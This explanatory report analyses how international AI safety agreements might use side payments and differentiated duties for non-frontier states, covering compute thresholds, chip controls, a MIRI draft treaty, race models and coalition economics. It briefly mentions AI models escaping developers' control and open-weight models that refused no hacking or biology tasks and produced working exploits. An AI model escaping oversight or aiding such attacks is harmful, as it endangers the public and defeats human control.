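# Side payments and differentiated obligations in international AI safety agreements

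## What would an AI safety agreement ask of states that build no frontier AI?

An international AI safety agreement would be a treaty or looser arrangement under which governments limit or supervise the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of the day. Researchers and campaigners have drafted several such agreements since 2023, but governments have adopted none of them. The companies that develop frontier AI are mainly in the United States and China, so "frontier states" here means those two countries. Every other country is a non-frontier state, whether it supplies chips, hosts data centres or only uses AI from abroad.

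Most of the draft agreements would also bind states that build no frontier AI, because chips can be moved across borders, data centres can be built wherever there is enough electricity, and a company barred from training a model in one country can look for another. An agreement would therefore require these states to take on work and give things up because of a danger they did little to create. Treaty negotiators have long faced the problem of whether states in this position will join and comply without getting something in return.

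### Payments, lighter duties and the principle behind them

A side payment is money, technology or another benefit that a state receives in return for joining or complying with an agreement. Under the North Pacific Fur Seal Convention of 1911, Japan and Canada stopped hunting seals at sea. In return, the United States and Russia, which held the main breeding islands, gave them a share of the skins taken on land.

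Differentiated obligations are treaty duties that differ between groups of states in content, strictness or start date. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which controls chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, gave developing countries with low consumption a grace period, allowing them to meet its limits ten years later than rich countries.

Common but differentiated responsibilities (CBDR) is the principle that all states share a duty to address a global problem, but in proportion to their contribution to it and their means. The 1992 UN climate convention applied this principle by calling on developed countries to take the lead. CBDR can justify side payments, lighter duties or both. It fits AI awkwardly because contribution and wealth are less closely linked than they were for emissions. The countries that had emitted the most by 1992 were mostly rich. The Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates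 are also rich but have contributed little to frontier AI, while China has contributed a lot and still considers itself a developing country.

Participation means formally joining a treaty, compliance means doing what it requires after joining, and defection means breaking or leaving it after joining. India never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968. North Korea joined in 1985, ran a secret plutonium programme as a member, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Money paid to a state at signature buys its participation but may not secure its compliance.

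### How far down the duties reach

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews the proposals made since 2023. Most would regulate any model trained with more than a set number of floating-point operations (FLOP). This threshold is a first filter, because models trained with more computation tend to be more capable, and capability can bring risk.

The proposed compute thresholds differ by as much as a factor of 10,000. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) would start at 10²¹ FLOP. Tolga Bilge's Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation would start at 10²³, and a plan by Robert Trager and colleagues for certifying whole countries would start at 10²⁴. The campaign group PauseAI would start at 10²⁵, the threshold above which the EU's AI Act presumes "systemic risk".

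An Nvidia H100, a training chip on sale since 2022, performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second at its peak, and a well-run training job gets perhaps 40% of that. At that rate, one chip would reach the lowest of the thresholds, 10²¹ operations, in 10²¹ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

| Proposal | Threshold (FLOP) | H100 chips that reach it in a month |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil | 10²¹ | 1 |
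| Bilge | 10²³ | 100 |
| Trager and colleagues | 10²⁴ | 1,000 |
| PauseAI | 10²⁵ | 10,000 |

The threshold in the top row of the table could bring a university laboratory in almost any country under the treaty, while the one in the bottom row leaves a state without a very large data centre with nothing to regulate. The choice of threshold therefore determines how many non-frontier states bear any real burden, before anyone discusses compensation.

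The threshold would also change over time. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computation, so the drafts provide for revision. Miotti and Wasil would have the parties meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the threshold, and Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, two researchers on AI regulation, have argued for revising it as often as every couple of months. A government that has nothing to regulate when it signs may find three years later that its laboratories are covered, even if it has bought no more chips.

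### Five duties and what each would cost

The lightest duty is to report where large data centres are, who owns them and how many advanced chips they hold. Such a register is practicable, unlike a register of algorithms, because computing hardware is "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable", a description that Scholefield and colleagues quote. The burden is mostly administrative, though rivals and military planners also learn from the register where a country keeps its computing power.

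Controlling the import and re-export of chips is more demanding. Customs officers have to recognise the chips, check the buyers and follow resales, and traders lose business. Border checks alone would not be enough, because a customer on another continent can rent a chip without moving it. In mid-November 2026 the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese firms rent computing power, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A week later the United States put Megaspeed and other South-East Asian companies on its export blacklist. Host countries therefore already bear part of this cost without a treaty. That lowers the incremental cost of joining one, which is the cost the treaty would add to what a state already spends or forgoes.

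Admitting inspectors could expose sensitive information and would reduce states' sovereignty. The treaty that Scholefield and colleagues recommend would require audits of models, information security and company governance, under a network of national AI safety institutes with authority to pause development when risks are unacceptable. An inspector in a commercial data centre may come near model weights, customers' data and, in some buildings, government work. The loss of sovereignty would be uneven. By early 2025, AI safety institutes existed in the United Kingdom, the United States, the EU, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada. Unless other states set up their own, officials from these few rich jurisdictions would inspect everyone else.

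To bar dangerous training, a state must pass a domestic law and enforce it against its own companies. Several drafts add upper tiers. Miotti and Wasil propose that only a single multinational consortium develop models above 10²⁴ FLOP. Bilge would reserve everything above 10²³ for a joint laboratory and forbid training altogether above 2.5 × 10²⁵. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is stricter still and would halt dangerous advances everywhere. A ban would take nothing this year from a country with no developer near the limit, but the country would give up the chance of having one later, and with it some independence from whoever controls the existing models.

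How strict the ban is in practice depends on whether developers must prove that a model is safe or governments must prove that it is dangerous. Miotti and Wasil want developers to supply affirmative evidence of safety. The researcher Luca Righetti assumes instead that policymakers will have to show danger, and he recommends tests that would persuade the public, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts with AI help could make a bioweapon. Requiring developers to prove safety suits a cautious regulator, but it also favours incumbents, since a start-up in Bengaluru or São Paulo may lack the staff that a large American laboratory has to prepare a safety case. Under either rule the evidence would be open to dispute. The UK's own institute has stated that present evaluations cannot certify a system as safe, so a government might have to stop a national company based on tests that the testers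 regard as immature.

The last duty, reporting incidents, covers cases such as a model escaping its developers' control, but nobody has settled what else counts. Wallstreetcn's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to Chinese state television, lists what any such scheme has to settle: which events a state must report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens if it fails to report. Reporting takes some staff time, causes some embarrassment, and can reveal a weakness before anyone has repaired it. But a state that reports also receives reports from the others, so this is the one duty of the five that a government might want for its own sake, provided the warnings do go both ways.

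### Four groups of non-frontier states

These costs differ between a country that makes lithography machines and one with no significant data centre. Non-frontier states can be sorted into four groups, though the boundaries between them are not sharp.

Chip-supply states include the Netherlands, whose company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and South Korea and Japan, which supply memory, materials and equipment. Their main burden would be lost sales, since they already have export-control offices to handle the paperwork. Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's most advanced chips, belongs in this group economically, but it has no seat at the United Nations and most governments do not recognise it as a state. It may be unable to join a treaty in the ordinary way, so an agreement would need a side arrangement to include its export controls.

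Data-centre hosts, such as the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Malaysia, have staked money, land and electricity on renting out computing power. Registers, chip controls and inspections all bear directly on that business. Many of their tenants are foreign, so the secrets an inspector might see belong to American or Chinese firms, which will have views of their own about the visit. Joining also has an opportunity cost that grows with the treaty's success: the stricter everyone else becomes, the more a haven could charge. (A haven is a state where restricted activity can continue because the state is outside the agreement or does not enforce it.)

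A third group, including India, Brazil and France, uses AI heavily and hopes to develop its own. Under a high threshold these states would lose little now, but they could lose a future industry and a good deal of pride. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025) places India and Brazil among the states seeking a balance between innovation and regulation, somewhere between the lighter American approach and the EU's emphasis on risk and rights. India stayed out of the NPT partly because the treaty divided the world into states that may keep nuclear weapons and states that may not. States in this group could object on the same grounds to a training ceiling imposed after two countries have already built their models.

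Many states, including Malawi, Laos and Fiji, have little AI infrastructure. A ban on large training runs would take away nothing they now have, and they might have no data centres to report to a register. The administrative burden is heavier for them than for other states, because a ministry with three people working on digital policy must still write the law, train the customs service and send someone to the meetings. Supporting those tasks would cost little. These governments mostly want AI diplomacy to give them access to the technology, which separate initiatives, including a Shanghai-based AI organisation and a UN fund, address.

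Some countries belong to two groups. The United Arab Emirates hosts and trains models, and South Korea supplies memory chips and develops models. A country can also move from the last group to the second within a couple of years through one large construction project.

The pattern across these groups differs from that in ozone and climate agreements, where the case for compensation rested on poor countries facing costs they could not easily meet. In AI, the largest immediate costs of joining fall on rich or middle-income states that sell chips or rent out data centre space, and the poorest states lose least. A fund that covered incremental costs would therefore send much of its money to countries like the United Arab Emirates and the Netherlands. One that paid according to need would send it to countries like Malawi, which have little AI development to limit, so the money would achieve very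 little restraint.

### Where diplomacy stands

Governments have so far mostly avoided the problem by asking for nothing binding. UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics covers all 194 of its members, and 48 countries and the EU have adopted the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mainly rich economies, as Hoxtell notes. Such wide participation is easy to get when compliance is voluntary, but no binding worldwide treaty on AI safety exists.

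The closest thing to an AI safety agreement so far is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024 as the first binding international treaty on AI. The Council is a human rights body with 46 member states, separate from the EU, and countries outside Europe may join its conventions. This convention requires parties to keep AI consistent with their commitments on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It sets no limits on training or chips, and it exempts national security uses and most private sector activity, where frontier development happens. China took no part in the talks.

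Hoxtell, drawing on interviews with people close to the negotiation, describes how the text became so thin through a trade-off between depth and breadth. Germany, France and other EU members held that wide participation mattered more than an ambitious text, and they could accept a weaker one because the AI Act already bound them to more. The United States, with Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom, pressed for flexibility on private companies. Civil society groups warned that the result would be a declaration of principles. Negotiators attracted states by lightening the duties for everyone, a third method besides paying states and giving some of them lighter duties. That may be tolerable for a convention on rights, but a limit on dangerous training would fail if it were weakened in this way.

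The frontier states are now in dialogue but have not yet agreed to any limits. During President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Their statements, both printed in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), match almost word for word, except that the White House uses "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. According to Wallstreetcn, people involved on the Chinese side said that time had been short and that they had left the specifics to November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported a week beforehand that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, expected the two countries to use that round to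 share testing methods and create a direct alert line for serious incidents.

The outcome in November was narrower. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for the technology to stay under human control. The day after the meeting, Bessent told CNBC that the two had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither side has explained how that will work. Caixin's opinion article of 24 November, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described the dialogue round as due that month, and it remains unclear whether the session took place or whether the incident channel is running.

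The same article notes that an incident channel helps only after something has gone wrong, and suggests that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before releasing a powerful system. Third countries have no announced role in either discussion. If a model escaped from a data centre in Johor, the September agreement would give Washington and Beijing a way to warn each other, but Malaysia would have no duty to report the escape and no right to be told about it.

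## Does an AI safety agreement need those states to join?

Malaysia's absence from the incident channel could matter a lot or very little, depending on how states' efforts combine to protect everyone. In a 1983 article, the economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished three ways efforts can combine, and Scott Barrett applied them to world politics in *Why Cooperate?* (2007).

Some shared goods depend on the sum of all efforts. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it enters the air, so a climate treaty without one small country loses only that country's share. Other goods depend on the weakest effort. Smallpox persisted in Somalia until 1977, and until it ended there, no country was safe from its return. For a third kind of good, the single best effort is enough. If one country deflects an asteroid, everybody survives. If gᵢ is the effort of state i, protection equals g₁ + g₂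 + … + gₙ for the climate, the minimum of the gᵢ for smallpox, and the maximum for the asteroid.

*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, finds all three patterns in AI. A breakthrough in proving that software behaves as intended would be a best-effort good, since others could copy it. Common standards for testing models need contributions from many countries. Monitoring follows the smallpox pattern, because unsafe development in one place can endanger everyone.

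A ban on dangerous training also seems to depend on the weakest effort, since one developer who carries on can undo the restraint of the rest. But smallpox could infect people in any country, whereas only a state with enough chips, electricity and engineers can host a frontier training run, so only the efforts of those states matter. The number of members a ban needs therefore depends on how many states are capable and how quickly that number grows.

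### The case for a small agreement

For now, an agreement needs only a few states to control the production of advanced AI chips, because production has bottlenecks besides ASML and TSMC. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the fast memory beside the processor comes mainly from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. China has its own supply chain, but MIRI describes China's progress as slow in a post on states outside MIRI's proposed agreement. If China, the United States and their close allies acted together, no other country could realistically produce a state-of-the-art AI chip.

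A small group of states may also have enough reason to act alone. Blomquist and colleagues use the economist Mancur Olson's term "privileged group" for actors who gain so much from a shared good that they will supply it whatever others do. If the American and Chinese governments came to believe that a runaway AI system could kill their own citizens, they would find it worth paying to police the rest of the world even if Brazil contributed nothing.

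Two governments can also change rules faster than two hundred. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a training threshold that takes two years to renegotiate would be nine times too loose by the time the new one takes effect. In an emergency, their draft would let the head of its technical body tighten a threshold immediately for thirty days, after which the United States and China would have to approve the change. The Council of Europe's negotiators had to satisfy dozens of governments, and their final text set no limits on training.

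### Why outsiders matter more over time

A haven can damage an agreement even if no one there trains a dangerous model. Blomquist and colleagues call the movement of developers to places with lighter rules "regulatory flight". MIRI adds that companies in a haven can undercut competitors who pay for safety and monitoring, and that those competitors will then lobby their own governments to stay out of the agreement. Researchers can move too. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ around 5,000 of them, and quote David Luan, then head of an Amazon research laboratory, as saying he would trust fewer than 150 people to build a frontier model with a very large budget. A haven would need to attract only a small part of this workforce.

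Smuggling makes the trade in chips harder to control than their production, because only a few companies make the chips, while smugglers can choose whichever port has the laxest customs office. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that smugglers had probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, despite American export controls. A data centre with 100,000 of these chips, each doing 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in under three hours.

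More efficient training would increase the number of capable states even without further chip smuggling. At the same speed, a cluster of 16 H100s needs about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. If efficiency tripled every year, after three years a developer could get the same capability from one twenty-seventh of the computation, and the same 16 chips would finish in 27 days. Scher and colleagues propose slowing this trend by banning research into more efficient training, but the ban would bind only members. MIRI expects that a state with few chips would need many years of research to offset the coalition's hardware advantage, but it gives no calculation.

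Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, give outsiders another shortcut. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) measured how many days open models took to match scores that closed ones had already reached. On 3 December 2026 the lag was 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, and 177 days for Amazon's Ergo. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found a longer lag of six to seven months for hacking ability in October 2026. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives four to seven months for slightly older models, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

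Public test scores may make open models look more capable than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months where the test data was public and eight to ten months where it was private, both under a year.

A model a few months behind the frontier can still be dangerous if it will do whatever its user asks. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking and biology tasks in a safety evaluation. Epoch AI reports that the model's successor, GLM-5.3, turned security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped to users into working attacks for about $1,000 each.

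Controlling open models does not necessarily require every state to join. The leading ones come from Chinese and American companies, so those two governments could stop the next release, though China would give up a commercial advantage. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, describes how Moonshot AI ran short of computing capacity within three days of unveiling Kimi K3 in July, and how releasing the weights could spread the model through other companies' machines. No treaty can recall models already released, however many states join. Scher and colleagues' draft would forbid members to train an existing model further with more than 10²³ FLOP, but 16 H100s could pass that limit in about ten weeks, and the draft leaves clusters of that size unmonitored even in member states.

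The remaining argument for broad membership is legitimacy. Most countries will use AI built elsewhere, and Blomquist and colleagues warn that safety rules written without these countries could repeat old inequalities and shut them out of the economic gains and later decisions. Legitimacy also affects enforcement, because inspectors depend on local police, customs officers and informants. A government that sees the rules as imposed from abroad can formally comply while doing very little to enforce them.

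### The MIRI draft: two states first, then everyone

Scher and colleagues' draft would start with the United States and China and work towards worldwide membership. The two countries would first declare certain uses of AI off limits, then notify each other of large training runs and test verification methods together. Other governments would begin by voluntarily disclosing their large data centres, and join once there is a formal treaty. MIRI aims for membership at least as wide as that of the NPT, which has about 190 parties.

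The authors estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Raschka's figure for Kimi suggests closer to three months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. That estimate may also be too long now, because a developer in a third country could start from a downloaded model instead of from nothing.

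Two members would not be enough even at the start. MIRI names Taiwan and the Netherlands as key players and says it is vital that countries with very large stocks of advanced chips join. The draft suggests copying Taiwan's nuclear arrangements. Taiwan is outside the NPT but admits inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency under a three-way agreement with the United States. Adding South Korea, Japan and the main data-centre hosts would bring the founding group to perhaps a dozen governments.

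A country that joined would have 120 days to find every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents (worth about $500,000 in 2025) and place it in a declared building. MIRI's *Summary* compares a cluster of this size to what a well-funded university laboratory owns. Training above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal. A developer would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors for any run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. ASML could sell a lithography machine to a customer in another member state only if the United States and China both agreed.

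These differentiated obligations are lighter for the strongest states. At first, only the United States and China would sit on the Executive Council, which would decide by consensus. A member would have to admit a surprise inspection within 24 hours, up to twenty times a year, but the council must approve each one unanimously, so either country could block an inspection of its own territory. Other members could propose amendments, but the council could ignore them. Scher and colleagues acknowledge a related problem, that looser verification for sensitive sites could hurt the agreement if states see it as unfair.

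In return, the council's members would pay the whole regular budget. MIRI also proposes technical help and cost-sharing for lower-income countries, and access to the coalition's computing clusters for socially useful work. The largest inducement is permission to keep buying and using chips. The draft sets a presumption of approval for chip sales to members and of denial for sales to outsiders, although outsiders could still rent monitored chips over the internet.

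MIRI would add import bans on AI services from non-members. As a last resort, the draft permits sabotage and military strikes against any state close to building superintelligence, whether or not it has signed. A state could leave with a year's notice, but only after handing over or disabling its large clusters and chip-making equipment. This makes signing nearly irreversible for a state that hosts data centres, which gives it a reason to bargain hard beforehand.

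States outside the agreement would cost the coalition money even if they had no dangerous programme, because members would still have to monitor them. MIRI notes that this cost is highest at the beginning, when few members share the work of monitoring many countries, and that small countries may hesitate to join for that reason. It expects the founders to carry most of the early burden, and outsiders' stocks of chips to shrink as the chips wear out and become obsolete. The claim that partial membership can work therefore depends almost entirely on controlling hardware, and it weakens as dangerous projects need less hardware.

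### Would self-interest lead states to stop?

All of this assumes that the two frontier states want a halt. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines when they would, using a game in which a frontrunner and a laggard each choose once between racing towards superintelligence and pausing. In the game, a win by a player who paused is always safe, while a win by a racer carries a 15% chance that humans lose control, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers.

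A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 1 − W. The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0, where the loser does as well as the winner, to 1, where the winner takes everything. Loss of control costs both players C. When both make the same choice, the frontrunner wins with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)),

where Δ is its lead in capability and σ is the uncertainty about what superintelligence requires. Racing against a rival who has paused improves a player's odds by a factor of e^B, where B = (1 − s)/σ and s = 0.85 is the racer's chance of keeping control.

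Suppose the rival pauses, and let q be the rival's chance of winning when both pause. A player then does best to pause as well if

C ≥ W(1 − e^(−B))q / (1 − s) − 1.

If the rival races, pausing is best only if

C ≥ sW(e^B − 1)q / (1 − s) − 1.

With W = 1 and σ = 0.1, two evenly matched states both race if they put C below about 1.6, meaning that they think losing control is less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. If they put C above about 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does. Between those values, each pauses only if it expects the other to. If one state has a large enough lead to win 95% of the time on equal terms, it pauses at any positive C, but the laggard races until C reaches about 3.9.

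Roussel and colleagues conclude that a moratorium can serve both states' interests if they fear loss of control enough, and they argue that this fear is growing. They cite open letters, opinion polls and the founding of AI safety institutes, mostly from 2023 to 2025. These are better evidence of concern among researchers and the public than among heads of government, and Trump's warning in Shenzhen about overregulation suggests that leaders' fear may not be growing.

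The model contains no third state, but its payoffs can be extended to one. A state with no chance of winning would gain nothing by racing, and a moratorium would spare it a 15% risk of disaster. It would therefore want the frontier states to stop and would not need to be paid to stay out of the race. It would also benefit from the moratorium even if it did not sign the agreement. Payment might still be necessary for inspections and chip controls, whose costs the model leaves out.

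A state with a small chance of winning is more troublesome, though it may be cheaper to persuade than it looks. Suppose C is 2 and a laggard has a 5% chance of winning if both sides pause. By racing while the leader pauses, it gains about 0.05, or a twentieth of the value of a safe win. With a 1% chance, it gains about 0.014. The model leaves out the cost of racing, so spending on chips and electricity would reduce these gains. A payment or penalty worth a few per cent of the value of world supremacy could change the laggard's decision, though that may still be a large sum.

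Pausing in this model also differs from the halt that MIRI proposes, because when both players pause, one of them still wins by building superintelligence with full precautions. In a winner-takes-all world, a third state would avoid catastrophe but gain nothing else. Sharing the gains would lower W, which would also help restrain the laggard. When W falls from 1 to 0.7, the highest C at which any laggard would still race falls from about 4.2 to 2.6. Benefit sharing could therefore make an agreement between rivals more stable as well as attract other countries to it.

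Roussel and colleagues expect that more players would shrink the range in which a moratorium holds, as an earlier model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman suggests. This applies only to states that can race, so a third or fourth frontier state would make a moratorium harder to sustain, but bringing Fiji into the agreement would not.

### Which duties need every state

Some of the five duties in the drafts depend more than others on wide membership to succeed. Chip controls have two rows in the table below because production and resale involve different countries.

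| Duty | How efforts combine | States whose membership matters |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting data centres | Weakest effort among states with clusters above the reporting limit | Large hosts if the limit is high; nearly all states if it is 16 chips |
| Controlling chip production | Weakest effort among producers | The United States, China, Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan |
| Controlling chip resale | Weakest effort among trading states | Nearly all |
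| Admitting inspectors | Weakest effort among states with clusters above the limit | The same states as for reporting data centres |
| Barring dangerous training | Weakest effort among capable states | Frontier states, large hosts and states with ambitious developers; more each year |
| Reporting incidents | Mostly the sum of efforts | States where powerful models run; others add useful warnings |

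Universal membership matters most for controls on resale, and it will matter more for the training ban if computation keeps getting cheaper. Half a dozen governments could run production controls, and safety research needs no treaty, so universal membership matters least for these. Incident reporting works with partial membership, but there is little reason to exclude any state, since reporting takes few resources and open-weight models can cause incidents anywhere.

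A state's bargaining power depends on how much the agreement needs it. The Netherlands or the United Arab Emirates could seriously weaken an agreement by refusing to join, so either can ask for something in return for joining. Laos could stay outside a training ban for years without anyone noticing, and would have little to offer until smugglers began moving chips through the country and its customs enforcement became useful.

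## When does paying states enlarge a coalition, and when does it backfire?

Each member of an agreement would rather leave it to the others to pay a state to join, so an offer of money changes the members' decisions as well as the outsider's. Economists have studied this problem since the early 1990s, mostly for pollution treaties, and their results seem to conflict. In some models money can bring every country in, while in others it achieves almost nothing or leaves fewer countries willing to sign.

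### What makes a coalition stable

No court or police force can make a sovereign state keep its promises. As Barrett argues in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* (1999), a treaty therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. In most models of this, each state first decides whether to sign. The signatories then choose the policy that is best for them as a group, while each outsider does what is best for itself.

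Let πᵢ(S) be the payoff to state i when the members are the group S. Write S − i for that group without state i, and S + j for the group with state j added. The coalition is stable if

πᵢ(S) ≥ πᵢ(S − i) for every member i, and

πⱼ(S) ≥ πⱼ(S + j) for every outsider j.

A coalition is internally stable if no member would gain by leaving while all the others stay, and externally stable if no outsider would gain by joining. Both conditions come from a 1983 study of cartels, whose members are similarly tempted to undercut the agreed price.

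Carraro and Siniscalco (1997), in *International Environmental Agreements*, call a coalition profitable if every member does better than it would with no agreement. Negotiators usually apply this test. Stability is a harder one, because a member of a profitable coalition may still gain by leaving if it can keep most of the benefit of the others' efforts without contributing its own. A government may therefore not sign a treaty even when shown that the treaty would make it better off.

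### Why similar states form small coalitions

The FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, has published a worked example of Barrett's model in which ten identical countries share a pollution problem. Each country gains 10 from every unit of pollution that any of them removes, and removing q units costs a country q²/8.

| Members | Payoff to each member | Payoff to each outsider | World total |
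|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 3,800 | 38,000 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 4,600 | 44,800 |
| 3 | 4,600 | 6,200 | 57,200 |
| 4 | 5,600 | 8,600 | 74,000 |
| 10 | 20,000 | – | 200,000 |

A country in a coalition of three gets 4,600 whether it stays or leaves, so it has no reason to leave. A country in a coalition of four gets 5,600 but would get 6,200 by leaving. The only penalty for leaving is that the remaining members clean up less, since they no longer take that country's interests into account, and this is too small to keep a fourth member in. The coalition therefore stops at three, and the world gets about 12% of the gain that full cooperation would bring.

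Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, reached the same pessimistic conclusion more generally, finding that when many countries share a resource, agreements can do little to improve on what the countries would do separately. With other assumptions about costs and benefits, many countries may sign, but only when full cooperation would achieve little more than acting separately.

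Side payments cannot keep a coalition of identical states together. In a coalition of four, each member would need another 600 to stay, and none has a reason to provide it.

Carraro and Siniscalco (1993), in *Strategies for the International Protection of the Environment*, found that payments can enlarge a coalition if some countries commit to staying in it. In the ten-country example, suppose the three original members commit to staying. Each gains 1,000 when a fourth country joins, and a payment of 600 is enough to persuade it. The three could also bring in a fifth and a sixth country and still gain overall, which would double the world total. Paying a seventh to join would use up their whole gain.

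This result depends mostly on the commitment, because each original member has 5,400 after sharing the cost of the fourth member and could still have 6,200 by leaving. Carraro and Siniscalco accept that such an agreement is only partly self-enforcing. Finus (2004) is more critical, objecting in *Modesty Pays* that the result follows almost trivially from the assumption of commitment. *Environmental Consciousness and Moral Hazard in International Agreements to Protect the Environment*, by Petrakis and Xepapadeas, assumes that the committed countries are the ones that care most about the environment. This makes the commitment more believable but doesn't explain why it would last, since a government could repeal a law its predecessor passed to bind the country.

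### When the gains can cover the payments

States that differ may be able to pay each other without any prior commitment. Let tᵢ be the payment that member i receives, which is negative if i is a donor. Member i stays if

πᵢ(S) + tᵢ ≥ πᵢ(S − i).

If the members finance the scheme themselves, the payments add up to zero. Adding this condition over all members therefore removes them and leaves

Σ πᵢ(S) ≥ Σ πᵢ(S − i), with both sums taken over the members.

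Payments can hold a coalition together only if its total payoff at least equals the sum of what each member would get if it alone left. The coalition can then pay every member that amount and share out any surplus. *Can International Environmental Cooperation Be Bought?* (Fuentes Albero and Rubio Jorge, 2008) proves a version of this condition that requires a surplus. A coalition has reached its final size only if it meets the condition and would fail it with one more member.

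Once each member receives what it would get by leaving, the members can divide the surplus however they like without affecting stability. They can give more of it to poor states, for example, or to those that contributed least to the problem. A sharing rule that looks fair can still give some member less than it would get by leaving. *Asymmetry, Optimal Transfers and International Environmental Agreements* (Colmer, 2011) compared several rules in a simulation with five countries. Giving each member its leaving payoff plus a share of the surplus stabilised a coalition that achieved 76% of the possible gain. The Nash bargaining solution, which splits equally what members gain over having no agreement, achieved 30%. The Shapley value, which rewards each state for what its membership adds, stabilised no coalition.

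### Which differences between states help

Fuentes Albero and Rubio Jorge model two types of country that differ either in how much pollution harms them or in how much it costs them to reduce it. In both cases, no coalition of more than three countries is stable without payments.

Payments can support much larger coalitions when some countries suffer more harm than others. Suppose each unit of pollution does 5 units of harm to one country and 1 to each of the others, and removing q units costs any country q²/2. In a coalition with three of the others, the vulnerable country is 70.5 better off than if it left. The other three are each 21.5 worse off than if they left, so they need 64.5 between them to stay. The vulnerable country can pay that and still be 6 better off than if it left.

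Larger coalitions require larger differences in vulnerability between countries. A country seven times as vulnerable as the others could keep four of them in the coalition by paying them. For a coalition of ten, the necessary ratio is about 16 in Fuentes Albero and Rubio Jorge's table, but about 19 according to their cost functions. They also find that no more than two highly vulnerable countries would pay, because a third such country would prefer to let the other two pay.

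Differences in cost do not have this effect. In that version of the model, the shortfall that payments would have to fill is proportional to (n − 1)(n − 3), where n is the number of members. This is negative only at n = 2, so only a coalition of two has money to spare, however much costs differ. All the countries value a cleaner environment equally, so none values it enough to pay many others to cooperate.

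Payments can, however, bring in more useful members even when they don't make the coalition larger. In Colmer's simulations with seven countries, the largest coalition that payments could hold together stayed at three members as the differences in cost widened, but its share of the possible gain rose from 24% to 46%. Without payments, the share fell from 9% to 2%, because only the two countries with the highest costs were willing to stay together.

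A long list of members can be misleading for the same reason. *Asymmetries in International Environmental Agreements* (Pavlova and de Zeeuw, 2012) finds that large coalitions can be stable without payments when countries differ in both respects, but only if they include countries that contribute very little. A small coalition of major contributors achieves more than these large coalitions do.

In "International cooperation for sale" (2001), Barrett had found that payments can enlarge a coalition when countries differ strongly, using a simpler model in which each country either pollutes or does not. If some countries have very little at stake, everyone knows that they will never join unpaid. This effectively commits them to staying out, so paying them adds members instead of replacing ones who would have joined for free. Where countries are more alike, Barrett argued in a 1999 article, compensating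 payments on their own have "virtually no effect" on how much cooperation an agreement can sustain. In the same article, he argued that the ozone treaty's fund mainly moved the problem from getting rich countries to cut their own emissions to getting them to pay for cuts elsewhere.

In an AI agreement, the case for side payments would depend on how much more the frontier states fear dangerous development abroad than other states do. Malaysia's higher inspection costs would not by themselves give the United States a reason to pay. If American and Chinese leaders came to see a training run in a third country as a threat to their own survival, while the host saw it mainly as business, conditions would be good for paying the host to cooperate. If leaders in both countries remain only mildly worried, they are unlikely to pay.

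The pollution models may make AI agreements look more fragile than they would be. In those models, a country that leaves still gets most of the agreement's benefit. A capable state that left a training ban and trained a dangerous model would lose most of the safety it hoped to keep for free, so it would gain less by leaving and the transfer condition would be easier to meet. But a capable state that cares little about safety can also demand a larger payment, because its refusal would harm the others so much.

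### Three donors and twenty outsiders

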